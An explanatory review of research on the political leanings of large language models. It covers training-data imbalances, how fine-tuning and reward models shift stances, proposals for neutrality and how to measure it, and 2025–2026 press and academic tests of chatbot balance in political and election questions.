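|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main web collection | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| OLMo 3, filtered collection | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| OLMo 3, example answers | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3, answer pairs | DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |
| Falcon2, web collection | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
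| Pythia, mixed collection | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones throughout the training data, most of all in the fine-tuning data. Only a small part of the fine-tuning data is political.

LLMs again classified the politics of the text, so their own lean could affect the results. On news articles that people had already rated, the classifiers correctly identified 75 percent of the right-leaning pieces but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. Missing more of the left-leaning text would make the imbalance look smaller than it is. The researchers also used published ratings of news outlets instead of a classifier, and found an imbalance in the same direction in the three pretraining collections they checked.

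They then measured the models' own positions with 239 policy statements from European voting guides. Each model answered every statement 2,160 times, across many wordings. The OLMo 3 base model already favored the same side as its later versions on most of the eight policy issues, though more weakly. Its positions correlated at 0.92 with those in its main pretraining collection. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's correlation with the fine-tuning data was 0.96.

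These correlations are weaker evidence of a cause than they look. Each rests on only eight policy issues. The four pretraining collections also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so OLMo 3 would probably match Falcon2's data nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues state that they have shown only an association. The counts and the base model's answers still fit the amplification account better than the idea that fine-tuning pushed a neutral model to the left, but the full sequence of stages comes from one family of models.

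Earlier work also found that later training moves models left, but from a different starting point. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a 2023 study by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, which found that base models tended to be more right-leaning and shifted left after fine-tuning. That study compared older models with opinion polls, so its starting point is not directly comparable with Ceron's. There is also evidence that the training text itself matters. According to *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Shangbin Feng and colleagues shifted models' politics in 2023 by training them further on partisan text, which also made the models worse at detecting misinformation.

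### Which part of the later training matters

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through both main stages of post-training. At regular intervals, the researchers asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o classified each answer's stance on the topic as supportive, opposed or neutral.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. After one Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. Nearly all of that change came in the first tenth of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, became more supportive of immigration, by 0.15. Neither dataset's makers set out to teach political values.

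Training on human preferences then changed less, and the researchers conclude that it rarely realigns a model's values. However, one preference method raised support for immigration by 0.18, more than training on Alpaca had. They attribute the generally small changes to the two standard datasets they used, in which the better and worse answers differed mostly in style. When they built pairs of answers that took opposite stances, DPO changed the models' stances substantially.

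Fulay and colleagues studied reward models, which developers usually train during RLHF to score answers as human raters would. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on matching topics, then ran them through three existing reward models. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. One had been trained on an Anthropic collection of human preferences that Bhatia and colleagues also used, and in their study training on it changed answers only modestly. A lean in the reward model may therefore carry over only weakly to the chatbot.

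Their more surprising experiment used no human preferences. They trained new reward models from Pythia base models solely to prefer true statements to false ones. The training data covered topics such as science and everyday facts, and they removed the little political content they found. In 11 of 12 cases, the resulting models still favored the left-leaning statements. A simple word-pattern model did not show the same lean on most of the datasets, so writing style probably does not explain it.

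This experiment comes close to testing Rozado's suggestion that neutral fine-tuning could bring out a lean from pretraining. Ceron and colleagues counted left- and right-leaning documents in four pretraining collections, and Pythia's had the highest ratio of left to right. The experiment is not conclusive, because GPT-3.5 may have written more persuasive statements for the left than for the right. The lean was strong on climate and labor unions, but on taxes the reward models preferred the conservative statements.

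### Competing explanations

In his 2023 brief, Rozado listed several possible sources of the lean. One was web text from universities and the news media, where most professionals lean left. The others were the people who rate answers, the instructions those people receive, and the developers' design choices. He later added that raters may choose what they think their employer wants. He has also become more cautious about the web-text explanation. News, academic papers and Wikipedia probably make up only a small part of a typical training collection, and he calls the source of the base models' mild lean an open question. The counts by Ceron and colleagues partly address this uncertainty because they come from samples of whole collections (apart from code and mathematics), not guesses based on a few well-known sources.

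Rozado's idea that ChatGPT passed its preferences to other models trained on its text has less support. Models trained on WildChat, which consists of GPT-3.5's replies, became more neutral, not more left-wing. This doesn't rule the idea out, because GPT-3.5 often argued both sides in free text and still scored left on quizzes. But *The Hidden Bias* (2025) proposes that similar web text could explain why different companies' models resemble each other, without any copying. The positions expressed in the pretraining data of OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia are much the same on the eight policy issues, though the datasets do not overlap.

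*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) attributes the lean to the goals of the later training. It argues that the usual aims, to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, rest on values that correlate with left-wing ones. If so, a company could produce a left-leaning chatbot without intending to. This explanation would fit a lean that grows after pretraining. An imbalance in the example answers would fit it too, and OLMo 3's fine-tuning data has a large imbalance.

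Tam doubts that there is a lean to explain. When she gave Llama 3.1 8B the openings of political sentences, the base version took sides, while the conversational version wrote balanced summaries. She also pushed the models' internal activity in a direction associated with progressive advocacy. The base model began to write like a progressive advocate, but the conversational model's text stayed balanced. She argues that later training leaves a model's knowledge of partisanship intact but keeps it from affecting what the model writes, and that forced-choice tests may create the left lean that others report.

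That may well be right for this model and these prompts, but it fails as a general explanation, because Rozado also found a left lean in the models' free writing, even for the closely related Llama 3 8B, and American readers saw one in most companies' models.

Researchers can test these explanations on OLMo 3 by changing its fine-tuning data and retraining it, but not on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whose makers do not disclose what the training data contains.

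## What a politically fair chatbot would do

In his 2023 brief, Rozado separates empirical questions, which evidence can settle, from normative ones, which depend on values. He thinks a chatbot should answer empirical questions directly, for example by saying plainly that vaccines do not cause autism. On normative questions, such as those about abortion, immigration quotas, gender roles or the death penalty, he thinks it should offer reliable sources and a range of legitimate views without taking a position. He particularly objected to ChatGPT taking sides on such questions while claiming to be neutral.

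In his 2025 report, Rozado keeps this rule and adds ways to enforce it. He wants developers to publish measurements of each model's political preferences and information about its training data and the feedback that shaped it. Independent organizations would monitor the models, because he does not think the public should rely on companies to check themselves. Regulators could act against misleading advertising about a model's impartiality, and governments could set standards for the models they buy.

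### Two opposite worries

Rozado worries that if every chatbot has the same outlook, society could lose some of the variety of opinion it needs to solve hard problems. People might also divide into those who trust chatbots as authorities and those who see them as tools of manipulation. He also worries that if cheap fine-tuning gives each political camp its own chatbot, people may choose the one that agrees with them and hear less from anyone else.

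A chatbot that presents several views would avoid both problems, at least in conversation. Rozado also mentions agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Presenting several views would help less with these, because an agent eventually has to choose an action even when the views conflict.

Rozado's case for customizable systems is harder to reconcile with these recommendations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Portraits of 17th Century Physicists* (February 2024), he complained that Google's Gemini had put diversity ahead of historical accuracy when he asked it for such portraits. He suggested letting users adjust that trade-off themselves, because he did not want a small elite to settle it for everyone. He acknowledged that this risked "filter-bubbles on steroids".

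A neutral default with optional settings would remove some of the tension. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed much the same in 2023. However, Rozado's version would also let users decide how much accuracy to give up for their values, which conflicts with his advice that chatbots put facts first. He has not explained how he would reconcile the two.

DepolarizingGPT was an attempt at a compromise. Its website shows its answer next to those of LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT, so users don't have to choose a side. Its makers, Rozado and McIntosh, say in *How artificial intelligence can be used to reduce polarization* that bias "always exists" and that showing it is better than denying it. They admit that some of DepolarizingGPT's answers fall short. They also had to decide which opinions to include, and Rozado told Fox News that they had avoided sources with "deranged viewpoints".

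### Whether neutrality is possible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that every way of handling a political question favors something. A moderate answer is itself a political position, silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger, and even airing all views rests on tolerance and civility, which some people reject. Nobody can fully verify neutrality either, since the effects of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. And because a model's output is partly random, it could be balanced on average and still give one-sided answers to particular users.

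These arguments work against perfect neutrality, but some answers can still be less biased than others. Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it.

| Approach | What the developer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Has the model decline the question | Users learn nothing, and refusing only one side is a bias |
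| Avoidance | Has the model give related information but no answer | The related fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | Has the model present all reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | Labels one-sided answers as such | A label does not remove the answer's influence |
| Uniform neutrality | Makes answers the same for every user | It rules out personalization |
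| Reflective neutrality | Lets the model mirror each user's politics | It can reinforce what users already believe |
| System transparency | Publishes the model's known leanings | People who know of a bias can still be swayed by it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Adds to a market of models with different leanings | Users may get contradictory answers and not know whom to trust |

Uniform and reflective neutrality contradict each other, so a developer has to choose which kind to aim for. Uniform neutrality requires a model to answer a question in about the same way regardless of the user's details, while reflective neutrality requires the answer to vary with them. In 2024 Rozado recommended something close to reflective neutrality, and in 2025 something close to reasonable pluralism and system transparency. His recommendations therefore differ less from those of Fisher and colleagues than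 the title of their paper suggests.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, offers a way to measure success. Researchers would show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly includes their view among others. The best answer is the one with "maximum equal approval". Suppose that three answers get these results:

| | Approval on one side | Approval on the other |
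|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 80% | 30% |
| Answer B | 55% | 55% |
| Answer C | 60% | 58% |

Stray's definition requires the same approval percentage on each side, which selects B, even though C has higher approval from both groups. He also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, which selects C because its lower figure (58) is higher than B's. The second version seems preferable, since strict equality can reject an answer that more people on each side approve of.

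With this measure, a survey could partly settle what would otherwise be a philosophical argument. The measure doesn't specify which groups count as sides, and Stray calls deciding this perhaps its most challenging part. He adds that on a bitter dispute, even the best answer might satisfy only 20 percent of each side.

He also rejects the idea that a choice of partisan products is enough. No company can work out the right position on every dispute in every country, so a widely used model needs a sensible default. It isn't clear whether people want a neutral default. Fisher and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views. But Andrew Hall, who worked on the study of how Americans perceive slant, says its participants preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their party.

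### Facts and the political midpoint

A balanced answer can be wrong if one side is wrong about the facts. The Decoder raises this objection to sorting answers into left and right, arguing that on some topics right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. The writer Matthew Yglesias made the point more bluntly in a social media post quoted in Racket News' *Humans, Unite*: "The most advanced technology in the world has progressive views". His joke fails as an argument because a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning was enough to make an equally advanced model give conservative answers.

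Rozado's distinction addresses the part about science, since he does not ask a chatbot to place itself halfway between the parties on vaccines. It addresses the part about human rights less well, because people's disagreement about what those rights are and how to weigh them is normative.

Rozado lists the death penalty among the questions that chatbots should leave open. *The Washington Post* asked six models about it in June 2026. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models argued against the death penalty, although most Americans have supported it for decades.

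Parts of the death penalty question are empirical, such as whether executions deter murder, how often courts convict innocent people and what a capital case costs. On Rozado's rule, a chatbot should report the evidence on these points, including any disagreement among researchers. Other parts are normative, such as whether some murderers deserve to die and how great a risk of executing an innocent person is acceptable. Public support doesn't settle either kind of question. By this standard, those two models were wrong to take a side, and siding with the majority would have been no better.

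A chatbot following the rule might write: "Supporters say the death penalty gives justice for the worst murders and may deter others. Opponents say it risks executing innocent people, costs more and is applied unequally." This takes no side, but it gives opponents three reasons and supporters two, and it leaves out the victims' families. A chatbot can use Rozado's distinction to decide which claims to assert and which to attribute to others, but not which true or arguable points to include. Stray warns that a writer can mislead people without stating anything false, by choosing which facts to include. His survey measure would be more useful for choosing the points.

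The *Post* also asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Gemini gave arguments for both sides, and no other model gave any in favor. Rozado asks for neutrality only on "lawful" normative issues, and it is unclear what "lawful" means here, because American law permits people to hold the opinion but the United Nations Charter prohibits such conquest.

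### How the press, OpenAI and Washington responded

Rozado and McIntosh write that RightWingGPT drew attention from *The New York Times*, *Wired* and Fox News. The *Times* story, excerpted in Slashdot's *Researcher Builds RightWingGPT to Highlight Potential Bias in AI Systems*, treated it mainly as a warning that independent programmers could now build chatbots to serve their political aims.

Conservative outlets took more interest in the lean itself. Campus Reform, which covers universities from a conservative viewpoint, interviewed Rozado in *Q+A* (Kearns). He said that nobody outside OpenAI could know the source of ChatGPT's bias, and he called for independent experts to audit such systems with access to their training data and filters. In 2024 an outlet that AllSides rates as leaning right covered the 24-model study under the headline *A.I. IS left-wing and biased against conservatives,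 study confirms* (AllSides). The second half of the headline goes beyond what the study tested, because it measured the models' own answers and not how they treat conservatives.

In 2023, Rozado separately studied how OpenAI's system for detecting hateful comments treated different groups. He tested it with insults made by combining 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates. The system was more likely to flag an insult aimed at liberals than the same insult aimed at conservatives, and more likely to flag one aimed at women than at men. These results apply to a filter from January 2023, not to the chatbots in the later study.

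The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published both that brief and the 2025 report. Readers may reasonably consider its politics when they read the recommendations. The measurements are easier to check because Rozado posted the prompts, the models' replies and the labels for the 2025 study online.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, worded from charged liberal to charged conservative. It defines bias as any of five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political language, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing political questions without good reason. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models tested, graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1.

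The older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. The models did well on neutral prompts and worse on emotionally charged ones, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. OpenAI's test is closer to ordinary use than a quiz, but OpenAI used its own model to judge its own models. The overall score also measures the amount of bias but not its direction, so it cannot be used to confirm or refute a left lean.

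OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01 percent of all responses would equal 10 percent of the political ones.

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. It requires the models that federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models must not favor, so it defines neutrality partly by opposition to one side's ideas. Rozado had recommended government purchasing standards six months earlier, but the timing alone does not show that he influenced the order. There is no stronger evidence that he influenced OpenAI, whose post criticizes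 multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass but does not mention him.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, issued a statement in 2026 about companies that might slant AI answers for ideological reasons. The New Republic criticized the statement's evidence. The statement's only example of a company that might be tempted to do this was based on a Fox News story about one Anthropic employee, and it mentioned xAI only in a footnote about advertising.

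### Tests of balance in 2026

The *Post*'s June test gives some evidence on whether balance is achievable. A reporter read each model's answers to political questions from the earlier study of perceived slant and recorded whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder gives the results by model:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
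| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya, from the right-wing site Gab | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers, and Claude did so in 57 percent. GPT-5.5 gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once.

The companies objected to the method. Anthropic told Schaul that Claude normally has more room for context than the 30 words the *Post* allowed. OpenAI could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. But the *Post* asked every question five times, and an AI labeler agreed with the reporter's categories in 98 percent of cases.

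The word limit probably made some models look more one-sided than they are in normal use. It does not explain the differences between them, since all six had the same limit and Gemini still presented both sides nearly every time. In early 2025, Fisher and colleagues had found that GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3 percent of its answers to political opinion questions. They used different questions and had GPT-4o label its own answers, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that measured balance depends heavily on the format.

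Gemini also seems to have changed. Mowshowitz complained in 2024 that it often refused to argue for one side of an issue but would argue for the other. Gemini's later result is good evidence that a company can get a model to present both sides consistently, though presenting both sides is only one kind of fairness.

In October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, tested two newer models on the American midterm elections. It gave each model web search, asked whom to vote for in a given race and told it to name one candidate without hedging. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report, gives the counts for 479 races, with three answers per race:

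| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Total answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Democrat chosen | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican chosen | 29 | 952 |

The widely reported figures, 97 percent Democratic for GPT and 92 percent Republican for Grok, leave out refusals and minor candidates. As a share of all answers, they fall to 75 and 66 percent, which is still a very large split. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report, GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

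This is a clear exception to the claim that all models lean left. But it may have more to do with Grok's web searches than with the model itself. When Parikh turned search off and supplied the candidates' names in 30 races, GPT still chose 24 Democrats and only one Republican. Grok declined to choose in 27 races and picked the Democrat in the other three. Its earlier searches had often returned conservative sources, including a Christian voter guide in 39 percent of answers. However, the follow-up changed both the search setting and the information about candidates at the same time. Grok's requests also carried about 1,240 tokens of added text that the researchers could not see, which may have affected its choices.

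Rozado's quizzes did not use web search, so the October result does not contradict his findings. But it means a model's lean on a quiz may not predict the lean of a product that combines the model with a search engine and hidden instructions.

OpenAI objected that the study used a developer interface and a prompt that required a recommendation, whereas ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. The Algorithms+Elections Project's audit supports the point about declining, since only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. The answers still slanted slightly toward each user's own party through what they emphasized, so an answer can be unbalanced without naming a candidate. Parikh told TechCrunch that simple prompts later got the consumer apps to recommend candidates, mostly in line with his earlier results.

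GPT and Grok agreed in fewer than 10 percent of the races. Fisher and colleagues' definition of neutrality through diversity requires only that different systems' answers vary by more than some threshold, so this disagreement would count as progress. But for a voter who consults only one of them, it looks much more like Rozado's second worry.
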